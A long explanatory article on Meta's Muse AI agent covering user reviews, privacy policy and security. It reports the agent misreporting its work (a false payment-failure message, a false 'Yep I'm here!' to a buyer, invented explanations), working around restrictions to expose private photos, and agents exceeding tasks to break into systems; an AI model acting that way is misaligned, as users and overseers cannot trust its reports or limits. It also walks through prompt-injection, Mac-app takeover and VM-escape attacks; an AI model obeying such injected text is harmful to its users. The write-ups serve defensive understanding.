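Muse did better when it acted without being asked. It monitored the weather forecast and sent umbrella reminders. It also noticed an overseas trip in Koh's iPhone calendar, and pointed out the visa requirements for business travel and the digital arrival card she would need. The visa warning is more impressive, because Muse had to connect a calendar entry with a country's rules for visitors. Those rules depend on nationality and the purpose of the trip, so a traveller should still confirm them. Even so, the warning is useful, because checking it takes a few minutes and could save the trip.

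Meta tells users during registration that Muse may make mistakes and that they should review its work. Users can also stop Muse and take over its browser, which is probably the quickest fix when it gets stuck on a login page.

### Reviews from the earlier launches

Reviewers in Muse's first markets also had most success with searching and monitoring. For *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) gave the agent several daily jobs, including searching eBay twice a day for old electronics such as Palm handheld computers and Apple PowerBooks. At first it returned items that were in bad condition or not quite what he collects. He then told Muse to include only items in excellent condition or still new in their boxes, put the newest listings first, and leave out anything he could not buy immediately at a fixed price. After that it "worked perfectly" and replaced about half an hour of searching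 each night.

Muse also searched the many publicity emails in his Gmail inbox for products he could review. It found an important offer he had missed, and it now tracks whether he has replied and what the agencies send back. It collects news stories for him every couple of hours, and it took only a few messages back and forth to match them to his interests.

All this used about 6% of Radochia's free weekly allowance per day, or roughly 42% over a week. That supports Meta's claim that the free version is enough for most people, at least those who mainly want searches and summaries. He was still unsure about letting an AI make purchases, and he praised Muse for its other functions.

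The Tom's Guide article *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* was just as enthusiastic, though mistakes in reminders and alerts matter little.

### A hotel room booked twice

According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary of a test by a journalist at The Information, the journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California, and supplied card details through a process involving Stripe and the bank Chase. Muse then displayed an error message saying that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through.

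When the journalist showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a Marriott confirmation number. But it had made two bookings for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one so that the journalist would not be charged another US$408, plus taxes and fees. AI agents wrote Le Fil IA's summary and no person read it before publication, so the finer details may be wrong.

Muse may have tried again after the apparent failure. If the reply to a payment request is lost, a program cannot determine whether the payment went through, and a second attempt may pay twice. The usual precaution is to check for an existing booking before retrying. An approval prompt offers little protection, because a user who believes the first payment failed has good reason to approve another.

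Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong, so it can fail fairly often even if it rarely makes a mistake on any one step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Muse gets each step right 98% of the time and that a hotel booking takes 20 steps. If it never recovered from an error, it would complete about 67% of bookings correctly, or about 90% if it got each step right 99.5% of the time. Muse can notice and correct some errors, so its real record should be better than this calculation suggests.

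### The keyboard sale in Toronto

The best-known complaint about Muse concerns a second-hand MX Keys Mini keyboard that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, was selling on Facebook Marketplace in late September. As an experiment, he let Muse handle his listings for the day (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard. Robb, who called the price a "lowball", was not at home and did not know that anyone was coming. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, set out what happened next, using a screenshot of the message that Muse later sent Robb:

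- At about 9.15 pm the buyer reached the building. He messaged several times, but nobody came down.
- At 9.27 pm Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!"
- At 9.38 pm the buyer left without the keyboard. He gave Robb a negative rating.

The buyer had an agreed price, an address and an assurance that the seller was in, so he must have thought an ordinary seller was wasting his time. Muse apologized to him from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. Late that night, it told Robb what had happened. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. Robb and the buyer later made amends.

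David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote on X that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this and said Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived.

Robb later reviewed the activity with Meta, and what he learned largely reconciles the two accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, Robb had given Muse the building's address as a pickup location when he asked it to handle inquiries. He had also chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse send replies without asking each time. He learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted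 an offer or arranged a visit.

Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer.

EconoTimes is not a strong source, but its account of the permissions is believable because much of it comes from Robb and weakens his own complaint. EconoTimes also reports that The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange, so the story does not depend entirely on what Muse told Robb.

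Meta's finding addresses only part of the complaint. Permission to send replies may explain how the address got out, but Muse also falsely told a stranger "Yep I'm here!", which was an error whatever Robb had allowed. Muse either had no information about where Robb was or failed to use it.

### Permissions that are broader than they look

Muse seems to have stayed within a permission that was much broader than Robb realised. Early on, it was reasonable to suspect that Muse had ignored Robb's settings. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) left open whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority Robb had already given it. The later details favour the second explanation.

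The two problems need different remedies. If Muse sends a message after the user has forbidden it, the software has failed, and Meta's engineers can look for the fault and fix it. But the software may have worked as designed if the user misunderstood a permission that allowed the message, in which case Meta has to change the permission's scope or description. Better security checks would not have helped Robb, because a check of his settings would have found "Allow Always" and let the reply through.

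The approval prompts for purchases and emails would not have helped him either, because Robb was selling and Muse was writing through Marketplace.

Much of the trouble comes from granting permission by type of action. Permission to "Send Marketplace messages" covers both "Yes, it's still available" and "Come to my home tonight", which few sellers would consider equally sensitive. Meta could require separate approval for disclosing an address, accepting a price or agreeing to meet, even when ordinary replies go out automatically. This would add prompts, which people choose "Allow Always" to avoid, but a seller might see only one or two per sale, compared with dozens of routine questions. Sood would similarly let an agent answer questions about availability or negotiate within a preset price range, but not arrange a pickup.

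Veronica Rivera, who researches cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", and that the risk depends on which keys. Robb had let the agent handle his Marketplace replies without knowing that it could also make appointments at his home.

A seller who lets Muse answer buyers can avoid most of this risk by naming an MRT station as the meeting point and keeping her home address out of the instructions. She can also approve replies one at a time until she has seen what Muse tends to write.

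Agents can also exceed their permissions. In 2026 several leading AI companies, including Meta, disclosed that agents had gone beyond their tasks during testing and broken into other organisations' systems.

### Can users rely on what Muse reports?

In another dispute in September, Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., reported that Muse had read his private messages on a Mac without permission. Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, rejected the claim.

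Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether it was technically possible. Reece develops a Mac app that, like Muse's, runs outside Apple's "sandbox", a set of restrictions that confines an app largely to its own files. He added code that tried to open the Mac's message database. The operating system blocked this because the app did not have Full Disk Access, which the user must switch on. He then tried to make his app control another program that might already have that access. The Mac displayed a confirmation request, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

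Reece concluded that Muse could not have read the messages unless Aten had allowed it. His test is good evidence of how a Mac normally behaves, but it doesn't show what happened on Aten's machine. Aten may have granted some broad access earlier without realising it covered his messages, which would fit both accounts and make his case similar to Robb's.

The dispute became harder to settle when Muse told Aten that it had read his notifications, an explanation Reece believes it made up. Language models often make up explanations when a user asks why something happened, because they write a plausible answer that isn't necessarily based on a record of what the program did. Similarly, Muse's message about the hotel payment was false, while the card statement was correct.

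A false report of success can do more damage than a failure the user knows about. If Muse wrongly says it has cancelled a restaurant booking, the user won't know to phone the restaurant. For anything involving money or an appointment, users should look for evidence from the other party, such as a hotel's confirmation email or a charge in their banking app. Muse's audit trail should also be more trustworthy than its chat explanations, provided that ordinary software, rather than the language model, compiles the trail.

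### Do shopping agents choose well?

A user can refuse a bad offer at the approval prompt, but she may never see the better offers that Muse passed over, so she depends on how the model chooses. In 2025, researchers were studying how other companies' models make such choices.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues built a mock online shop and tested agents running on models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings, reviews and labels, so if an agent chose the same product more often when it appeared in the top row, they could be confident that the position had caused the difference.

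The agents generally preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as people do, but the strength of these preferences varied sharply between models. All of the models favoured products in the top row, though the column they favoured differed. The agents tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored" and to favour those that the shop endorsed. The researchers also had an AI system make small changes to a seller's product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, and found that this could substantially increase the seller's share of sales.

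Human shoppers also favour the top of the page, so an agent with the same habit is not necessarily worse than its user. The effect on sellers could be larger, however, because millions of users of one agent would share the same bias, whereas people's own habits vary. A seller who learned to exploit that bias could gain from all of those users at once.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers studied a market in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. The 100 customer agents searched among 300 business agents for things such as restaurant meals and home improvements, exchanged messages with them, compared proposals and paid. The researchers measured how well customers did by subtracting the price of their purchases from what the purchases were worth to them.

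The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search worked perfectly and showed them the right businesses. They did worse as the number of options grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. These findings could become important for Muse if Meta gets businesses to use their own agents, as it hopes to do with the Personal Agent Protocol.

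Both experiments predate Muse and used models that are well over a year old, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often Muse chooses badly. Users can guard against the same weaknesses by asking for several offers with full prices and by stating their priorities before the search. Radochia's eBay results improved as soon as he stated his priorities first.

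## Can an attacker take control of Muse or read its data?

Researchers have taken control of Muse and read its data in demonstrations, but no published report describes harm to a real user. The most serious attack by outsiders became public on 20 November, about three weeks after Muse launched in Singapore. It is unclear whether Meta had fixed the flaws it used by the time of the launch.

How much an attacker can steal depends on how far they get. A successful prompt injection gets them into the sealed compartment where Muse works. To reach the user's real logins, they have to break out of the compartment into the rest of the user's virtual machine. To reach other users or Meta's own systems, they then have to break out of the virtual machine onto the physical server. People have found flaws at both boundaries.

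### Employees' reports before the launch

Meta put off releasing Muse in April 2026 to make it more secure, according to Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products. He said the extra work let Muse "cross the threshold" of Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy. But employees were still reporting problems in internal posts the week of the launch, according to Reuters' launch-day story, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026).

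In one case, someone asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around restrictions on its behavior and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Employees also reported that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission. Neither report mentions an attacker, but an agent that works around a restriction to finish its user's task might do the same for an attacker who has misled it.

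Other posts were about reliability. One employee had Muse watch for tickets that sell out quickly, and wrote that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept getting logged out. Another employee was so pleased with Muse's travel arrangements that they called it "the third participant" on their honeymoon in Indonesia.

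Companies have staff test products to find such problems, so the posts are weak evidence about the version that reached Singapore seven weeks later. Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters about the incidents. Shah said it was impossible to promise that Muse would never make a mistake.

### Escapes from the virtual machine

In the weeks before the American launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let someone break out of a virtual machine. At least one could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive internal Meta databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). The article, from the technology news site 404 Media, draws on internal posts, security documents and an anonymous source at Meta.

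Several of the flaws were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines and keeps users apart. This is the worst kind of flaw for Muse, because an escape from one virtual machine could expose those of many other users.

Meta began an urgent repair effort on 27 August, twelve days before Muse's American launch. In an internal post dated 18 September, three executives described it as a "mad dash" after a "sudden spike" in reported escapes. Security teams worked nights and weekends, and the company restricted which parts of its network Muse's machines could reach. The work took several weeks, so some of it must have continued after the American launch. The date of the post suggests that most of the work was over well before Muse reached Singapore. Koebler does not report that anyone exploited the flaws.

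Koebler's source said Meta rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch. The source added that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That is one person's account of what colleagues believe, and Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. A Meta spokesperson told him the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

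### A takeover of the Mac app

On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could take over the Muse app. He could read what the user dictated, add instructions that Muse then followed, and sign in to the user's account to read the chat history. Because one account works on several devices, he could also give orders to Muse on his own iPhone. Muse reported the phone's exact location and listed the smart-home commands it could send. In his tests Muse drafted messages but did not send them.

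According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026), the attacker must first get a program running on the Mac, perhaps by tricking its owner into entering a command. The attack did not break Meta's cloud system. An attacker with a program on the Mac can already do damage, but macOS normally limits what one app can take from another. By controlling Muse, the attacker can do anything the user has allowed Muse to do, and security software may not notice because the commands come from a legitimate app.

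Wardle said it was "trivial to turn Muse into the ultimate backdoor" and urged people not to install it. His evidence does not fully support that advice for people who use Muse only on a phone. He published without telling Meta first, arguing that users should understand the risk and that publicity often gets flaws fixed fastest. Meta then issued what he called a "fix" (the quotation marks are his), apparently well before the Singapore launch.

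### A flaw that led to a clearer warning

Four days later, The Information reported another flaw, which an outside researcher had submitted through Meta's bug bounty. It could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, which holds data such as emails and files. An internal incident report initially rated the flaw "SEV-2", the third-highest of five levels. Meta typically uses that rating for incidents with significant impact. The word "initially" in Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) suggests Meta later changed the rating.

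Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. It did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and Reuters gives no date for a fix. Meta had a month to fix the problem before the Singapore launch and presumably did. The warning alone would do little, since users cannot see an attack hidden in a web page. At most, it might persuade them to connect fewer accounts.

### Shared chats that strangers could find

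Muse also exposed data in October without a break-in. Users could share a conversation through a web link that opened without a login. The links were too long to guess, but Meta had put each chat's title and secret code in a part of the address that other companies routinely record. The security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 of these addresses in a commercial archive, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026).

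Claroc opened a few hundred pages. Most were unremarkable, but some contained a small-business owner's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review for its chief executive, or a property investor's mortgage amounts and income. In the German-language report *Meta Muse*, Cornelißen (2026) also mentions a to-do list with a bank's fraud warning and part of an account number. Claroc found no evidence of misuse but could not rule out that someone else had found the links first.

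The firm reported the problem to Meta on 8 October and published its findings on 18 October. Meta suspended sharing on 20 October, after journalists had asked about it, and none of 40 links checked that day still opened. The Singapore launch came eight days later, so users there would have faced this problem only if Meta had restored the feature unchanged. Cornelißen points out that the old titles remain in the archives, and a title alone can reveal a lot.

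Sentinel and the approval prompts were of little use here, because the users had chosen to share the chats. They probably thought only the people they sent the links to would see the chats.

### From a web page to the whole machine

The attack that NebuSec published on 20 November began with Muse opening a web page, which it does routinely. A malicious page could alter the user's conversation history and stored memories, and send them to an outside server, without triggering an approval prompt. The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's browser with one in the Linux kernel to take full control of the machine. The Hacker News reports that this gave them access to the user's saved files, stored logins and Sentinel.

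The shared kernel let the attack reach the programs that guard Muse. Stand-in tokens do not protect against an attacker who has the real credentials. The approval prompts would probably not help either, because the attacker also runs the program that controls when they appear. Repairing the browser and the kernel would not remove any false memories planted this way.

NebuSec's attack was a laboratory demonstration. It stayed within one user's machine and did not break into the server beneath it or into anyone else's data. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed every weakness before publication, but Meta has not confirmed the fixes or commented on the research. NebuSec does not say whether anyone lost data before the fixes. If Meta finished them just before publication, people in Singapore used a vulnerable Muse for up to 23 days.

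The flaw behind Meta's new warning in September also gave access to a user's machine, so it may have been part of the same research. Neither Reuters nor The Hacker News connects the two.

### What the bug bounty shows

Meta offers up to US$300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine, the highest payout on its bounty website, and up to US$130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. Judging by the payouts, Meta worries most about these attacks and considers a successful prompt injection a realistic possibility, even after testing Muse on its own staff, simulating attacks and running a private bounty before the launch.

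Meta received reports of both the flaw that led to the warning and the shared links through the bounty. But a large bounty doesn't show that Muse is hard to attack. The sums are maximum payouts, and they don't indicate how many valid reports Meta has received or how quickly it acts on them. In Claroc's case, Meta took twelve days to suspend sharing. The proportion of attacks that succeed when outsiders try repeatedly would be a much better measure of Muse's security.

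### Why prompt injection has no complete remedy

Meta can fix a flaw in a browser or kernel once someone finds it. Prompt injection is harder to eliminate because Muse needs to be able to adjust its actions based on what it reads, and prompt injection exploits that ability. Sheasha expects Meta's safety systems to make Muse's mistakes rarer and less damaging, but not to prevent them entirely.

Suppose a user asks Muse to book a table for eight, and the restaurant's website says groups of more than six must book by email. Muse should follow that instruction even though a stranger wrote it. If the website also told Muse to include the user's last ten emails, Muse should refuse. A model has to tell these two instructions apart even though both appear on a web page.

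*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference is where an instruction came from and how much it changes the task. The team includes researchers from Google, several universities and Meta's own AI research laboratory. The paper compares the problem to that of web browsers, which constantly run code written by strangers but can usually identify which site it came from and apply fixed rules about what it may read. An agent has much more trouble telling where an instruction came from, and its model may not reliably follow a rule about which instructions take priority.

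A model's behaviour is also probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard correctly refuses 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance may be higher in practice, because attackers can use software to search for wording that looks harmless to the guard and still works.

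Models have improved since 2025, and the one behind Muse may be much harder to fool. If the chance of success per attempt fell to 0.01%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker who sent one message to each of a million users would still mislead about 100 agents. Attackers don't need to choose their victims, so a product with millions of users is attractive to them even if its defences rarely fail.

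Fixed rules avoid this uncertainty, but somebody has to write them, and the right rule depends on the task. In the researchers' example, an agent that has to comment on one numbered item on GitLab, a site for software projects, should be able to open that item and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else on the site. "Sort out dinner on Friday" is much harder to turn into a list of permitted actions, because nobody knows in advance which websites Muse will need. A rule that is too narrow stops Muse from finishing the job, while one that is too broad can permit what an attacker wants, much as the seller's "Allow Always" setting permitted Muse's reply to the keyboard buyer in Toronto.

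Two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write its plan as a program, so that ordinary software can check whether the plan matches the user's request. This works best when each tool has a clear meaning, such as "send this email to this person". Muse's connectors fit this better than its browser, where the same click can open the next page on one site and make a payment on another. The researchers think it is "perhaps impossible" to prove an agent safe while its security depends on a language model.

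### What limits the damage

Meta's design follows much of security researchers' advice. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend fixed checks and isolation at several levels of a system, because strengthening one part is rarely enough. Muse has both kinds of protection. Its checks on outgoing traffic suit an agent that uses a browser, since a web request reveals more about what the agent is doing than a mouse click does.

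Rival agents have had serious flaws too. The researchers describe eleven attacks on systems including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the programming agents Devin and Claude Code. In most of them, the system failed to control where information could go. One attack exploited ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenClaw, which Paul says was the model for Muse, often runs on its owner's computer, so an attacker who takes it over can put everything else on that computer at risk. Muse is safer than that setup, but it has less of an advantage over ChatGPT Work, which also gives each user a private server.

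The separate machine has passed one public test, since NebuSec's attack did not spread beyond it. It limits how many people a single break-in affects, but it gives much less protection to the person whose machine the attacker controls. If that person has connected their email, calendar and shopping accounts, the attacker may be able to read or use all of them.

The user can reduce that loss by connecting only the accounts she needs, keeping her email read-only and disconnecting services she no longer uses. If she suspects a takeover, she should withdraw Muse's access in the settings of each service she connected, such as Gmail, and change any password she has typed into Muse's browser. Otherwise an attacker who has copied her logins could keep using them after Meta has repaired the machine. She should then check Muse's memory for preferences she never expressed.

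## What does Muse learn about people, and what may Meta do with it?

Muse reads a user's accounts, so it can learn where her family lives, what she buys and who her friends are. Meta promises to keep this information out of its advertising systems, but it trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Company policy bars Meta from looking inside a user's virtual machine, though it is technically able to. Meta promised a version that would remove its ability to look inside for late 2026, but does not appear to have released it by early December.

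### What Muse can read

What Muse can read depends mostly on which accounts the user connects. The technology site tbreak lists connections to email, calendars, health and fitness services, smart-home tools, shopping, music and events. Sheasha also lists cars and Meta's Instagram and Facebook. In Singapore, the local partners could add records of hotel stays, flights and years of online orders.

Email probably reveals the most. Someone who connects her inbox so that Muse can find one airline offer may also give it bank alerts, clinic appointments, payslips and letters from her child's school.

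Muse also draws conclusions from what it reads. Meta advertises that Muse learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user. Its memory can therefore contain things that the user never told it and that appear in no single email.

### A delivery address and a list of hobbies

Emma Roth, a journalist at The Verge, connected her Gmail and Amazon accounts when she tested Muse in September. Muse named the state where she was visiting her family and said it had taken this from the shipping address on an Amazon order, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026).

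Muse used accounts that Roth had connected herself, and no attacker was involved. A human assistant who handled her parcels might have noticed the same thing. But few people think of a shopping account as a record of where their relatives live. Disconnecting Amazon might not have hidden the address, since shops often repeat it in confirmation emails.

Roth then asked what else Muse could find in her social media accounts. Muse listed interests including anime, CrossFit, Labrador retrievers, regional wildlife and nostalgia for the 1990s and 2000s, all frequent subjects in her short-video feed. The ad-topics page in her Instagram settings showed only a few broad categories, such as fitness routines and consumer electronics.

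Muse told Roth that it had read the list through Instagram's API, the channel that programs use to exchange data, which "surfaces more than the UI does". That may be true, or Muse may have made up the explanation and written the list itself after looking at her feed. Either way, the list described her interests in more detail than Instagram's settings did. This left her with "an uneasy feeling" about letting Muse sort her email and handle her credit card.

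### The advertising promise

In its American launch statement, Meta (2026) promised that Muse would not share people's conversations, or the data in their virtual machines, with Meta's ad systems. This is stricter than the company's general privacy policy, which lets it target ads using what people type to its other AI services, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*. A question about baby names could therefore affect someone's Instagram ads if she asks Meta's ordinary chatbot, but not if she asks Muse. Many users will not know that the rules differ.

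The promise covers Muse's conversations and the virtual machine, but an errand also creates records elsewhere. Suppose Muse buys a pram. The shop keeps its own record of the order, and many shops report their sales to Meta so that it can measure and target advertising. Meta could then show the user ads for baby clothes on Instagram without using any data from her virtual machine. Facebook has also expanded its policy to collect more about people's use of other companies' products, online and in person, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. A Marketplace message that Muse sends for her is activity on Facebook, so Facebook's own terms presumably apply to it.

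Critics mostly doubt that a company with Meta's business will keep such a promise. Constantin pointed out that Meta built the world's largest behavioural advertising business. Bode (2026), in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, went much further and called Muse "authoritarian-friendly mass surveillance". There is no public evidence that Meta has used Muse data for advertising, so Bode's phrase is too strong as a description of what Meta is doing now. It is fairer as a warning about what Meta could do, since Muse gathers in one place the kind of information that advertisers want.

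Tech Times UK wrote that Meta's history on privacy makes public trust hard to win back. In the best-known case, the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a US$5 billion penalty on Facebook, as the company was then called, in 2019 for deceiving users about their control over personal information. The case is relevant here because most of Meta's assurances about Muse are also about the user's control.

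### Training on conversations

Meta's promise on training is weaker. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that advises journalists on digital security, points out that Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models by default. Users can opt out, but they have to find the setting.

Training goes further than the processing Muse needs to do its job, because it uses text to change the model that everyone uses. Models can occasionally repeat unusual passages from their training data, so companies usually try to remove names and other personal details before training.

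The definition of "interaction" matters because Meta may leave a connected inbox out of training and still include a chat in which Muse summarises a letter from the user's doctor. That summary contains much of the letter's private information. It is therefore safer to opt out before connecting email or health services. Opting out later presumably stops further use of the user's chats, but engineers have no reliable way to remove one person's text from a model already trained on it.

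### Can Meta's staff look inside?

Meta executive David Singleton told Wired that Meta could technically look inside users' virtual machines, but that company policy does not allow it. SiliconANGLE concluded that users still have to trust Meta to act appropriately.

A policy of this kind is useful because it gives employees a clear rule, and Meta can dismiss people who break it. But Meta writes the policy, runs the machines and decides whether anyone has complied. Meta can also change the policy, and a court could order the company to hand over data it can read. The policy does not address the separate danger of outsiders breaking in.

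Some data also leaves the user's virtual machine in normal use, when it is sent to the language model or included in technical reports. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese-language analysis, adds that the browser can run outside the virtual machine. A rule against looking inside the machine does not determine who may see these copies or how long Meta keeps them.

Meta's staff can probably reconstruct what a user's agent did, at least sometimes, since the company investigated complaints like the one about the keyboard. It may have relied on technical logs, or the users may have agreed to a review, as the keyboard seller apparently did. Either would be compatible with the policy.

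### What "forget" can remove

Meta says users can always tell Muse to "forget" something, but this does not delete the email or order the fact came from. If the account is still connected, Muse could work out the fact again the next time it reads that email or order. To prevent this, the user has to disconnect the account or delete the original. The fact may also remain in old conversations and activity logs. According to XenoSpectrum, Muse's files persist between sessions even though the same virtual machine does not run continuously.

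Users must also know what to ask Muse to forget. Roth learned of the conclusion about her family because Muse mentioned it. Users can ask Muse to list everything it remembers about them, but the model writes the list and may leave things out. Asking Muse to open its memory files should give a more complete picture.

### Do the promises hold in Singapore?

Siew reported that Meta repeated its assurances about secure storage, hidden passwords and the user's choice of what to connect at the Singapore launch. But he was cautious, writing that Muse will "burrow through a user's data" to complete its tasks. He also called Singapore an unsurprising choice for an early launch because it is among the world's strongest adopters of AI.

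Meta made its promises on advertising and training in the American statement. They probably apply in Singapore too, since Meta presents Muse as the same product there, but Meta's privacy terms can vary by country. When Meta decided to use conversations with its ordinary AI products for advertising, it initially exempted the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, but not Singapore. For users in Singapore, the training setting in their own app and the terms shown at sign-up are therefore more reliable than an American guide. Singapore's data protection law determines whether Meta's practices are lawful there.

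### People who never signed up

To plan the dinner party in Meta's example, Muse has to remember the dietary restrictions of the user's friends, who have not agreed to have an AI agent record this information. A note that one friend eats only halal food strongly suggests that he is Muslim, and a note that another has stopped drinking may suggest a pregnancy or an illness.

An inbox raises the same problem on a larger scale, because other people wrote most of the text in it. It may contain a colleague's home address, a cousin's medical news or a tenant's passport scan. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Muse may be "spying on you whether you use it or not" and that there is no way to opt out.

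Muse lets Meta process people's messages, including those Google already stores in Gmail, and its software can combine scattered details about a person into a profile. This is a particular concern for people who have deliberately avoided Meta's apps. However, people have always been able to show a friend's letter to someone else, and nobody has demonstrated that Meta intends to spy.

Even low use of Muse could affect many of them. The earlier estimate of 160,000 accounts in Singapore is about 2.7% of the population. If all those users connected their email and were spread evenly across the population, someone who exchanges emails with 100 people in Singapore would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰) of writing to at least one Muse user. Many users will not connect their email, so the true figure is lower, but it would rise quickly as Muse spread.

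Meta's settings do little to help these people. Its promise to keep the data in a virtual machine away from the ad systems should protect a friend's emails as well as the user's own. But only the user can opt out of training, disconnect the inbox or tell Muse to forget something, and her friend may not know that she uses Muse.

Meta has a form for objecting to its use of third-party information in AI training, but AARP, the American association for older people, notes that Facebook does not guarantee that an objection will succeed. The form is also better suited to cases where a person knows what information Meta has. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Meta says its AI may use information about people without accounts if it appears in other people's public posts, such as in a photo caption. Those people can at least search for public posts, but they can't search their friends'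 inboxes.

For now, the most practical protection is users' own caution. They can leave Muse disconnected from accounts full of other people's confidential messages, such as a work inbox, and tell friends before letting Muse write to them.

### The version Meta cannot read

Muse Confidential VM is meant to replace the policy against looking inside a user's virtual machine with a technical barrier. Meta says it will encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta cannot access it. In September, Meta promised this feature for "later this year".

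Ordinary encryption protects stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to work on them, and whoever runs the computer can then read them. Meta plans to prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the processor keeps memory encrypted so that even the server's operator can't read it. The user also needs to know that the software inside is what Meta promised, not a version that secretly copies their data. The processor therefore produces a signed fingerprint of the software, called an attestation, which the user's device can check before sending anything.

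Meta already uses this method in WhatsApp for AI features such as message summaries. The phone compares the fingerprint with a record kept by another company and connects only if they match, as Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains. The phone then encrypts its request with a temporary key that Meta cannot obtain.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. They are described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Several would have allowed an attacker to read messages while the attestation still looked valid:

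- The system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used them to run code that recorded every message.
- The fingerprint also left out the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. Someone in control of the server could have added a fake device that read protected memory.
- The system believed the firmware's own statement of which security updates it had, so an attacker using old, vulnerable firmware could have lied.
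- Attestations carried nothing to show that they were recent. An attacker who broke in once could have reused a stolen one indefinitely to pass off a fake server as Meta's.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly before the launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, all minor, and gave its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the method can protect privacy, but only if engineers get very many details right. The first flaw on the list matters especially for Muse because Meta's own staff are among the people the Confidential VM is supposed to keep out.

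The hardware has limits too. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed the WhatsApp system, found that the system's guarantees rely mainly on protections built into AMD and NVIDIA chips. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a May 2026 analysis of a similar Meta service, notes that the graphics processors' memory and the links between the processors were not encrypted, as Meta acknowledged. An attacker would probably need physical access or great skill to exploit such gaps, so they are much less worrying than a system that Meta can open whenever it likes.

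Muse will be harder to protect than a message summary. NCC Group confirmed that the WhatsApp system keeps no user data after processing a request, so a break-in would expose little data from earlier requests. Muse, however, has to keep files, logins and memories for months. It also works while its user is asleep, so the protected machine must be able to use the user's key when their phone is off. Unless Meta gives the separate computers that run the language model the same protection, the data Muse sends to them could be readable there.

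The Confidential VM would mainly protect the user from Meta. Even a perfect one would not protect the data Muse sends to airlines and shops, or stop a web page from tricking Muse into giving data away. Meta let outside firms examine the WhatsApp system, and Trail of Bits' report is public. A similar audit of the Confidential VM, published before people put their email in it, would be much better evidence than Meta's promise alone.

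## What does Singapore's data protection law require?

The Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) requires Meta to tell Muse's users what it will do with their data and to get their consent, unless an exception in the Act applies. Meta must also protect the data and report serious breaches. People who use Muse for their own errands have no duties under the Act. Their friends, whose messages Muse also reads, have rights against Meta but will find those rights hard to use.

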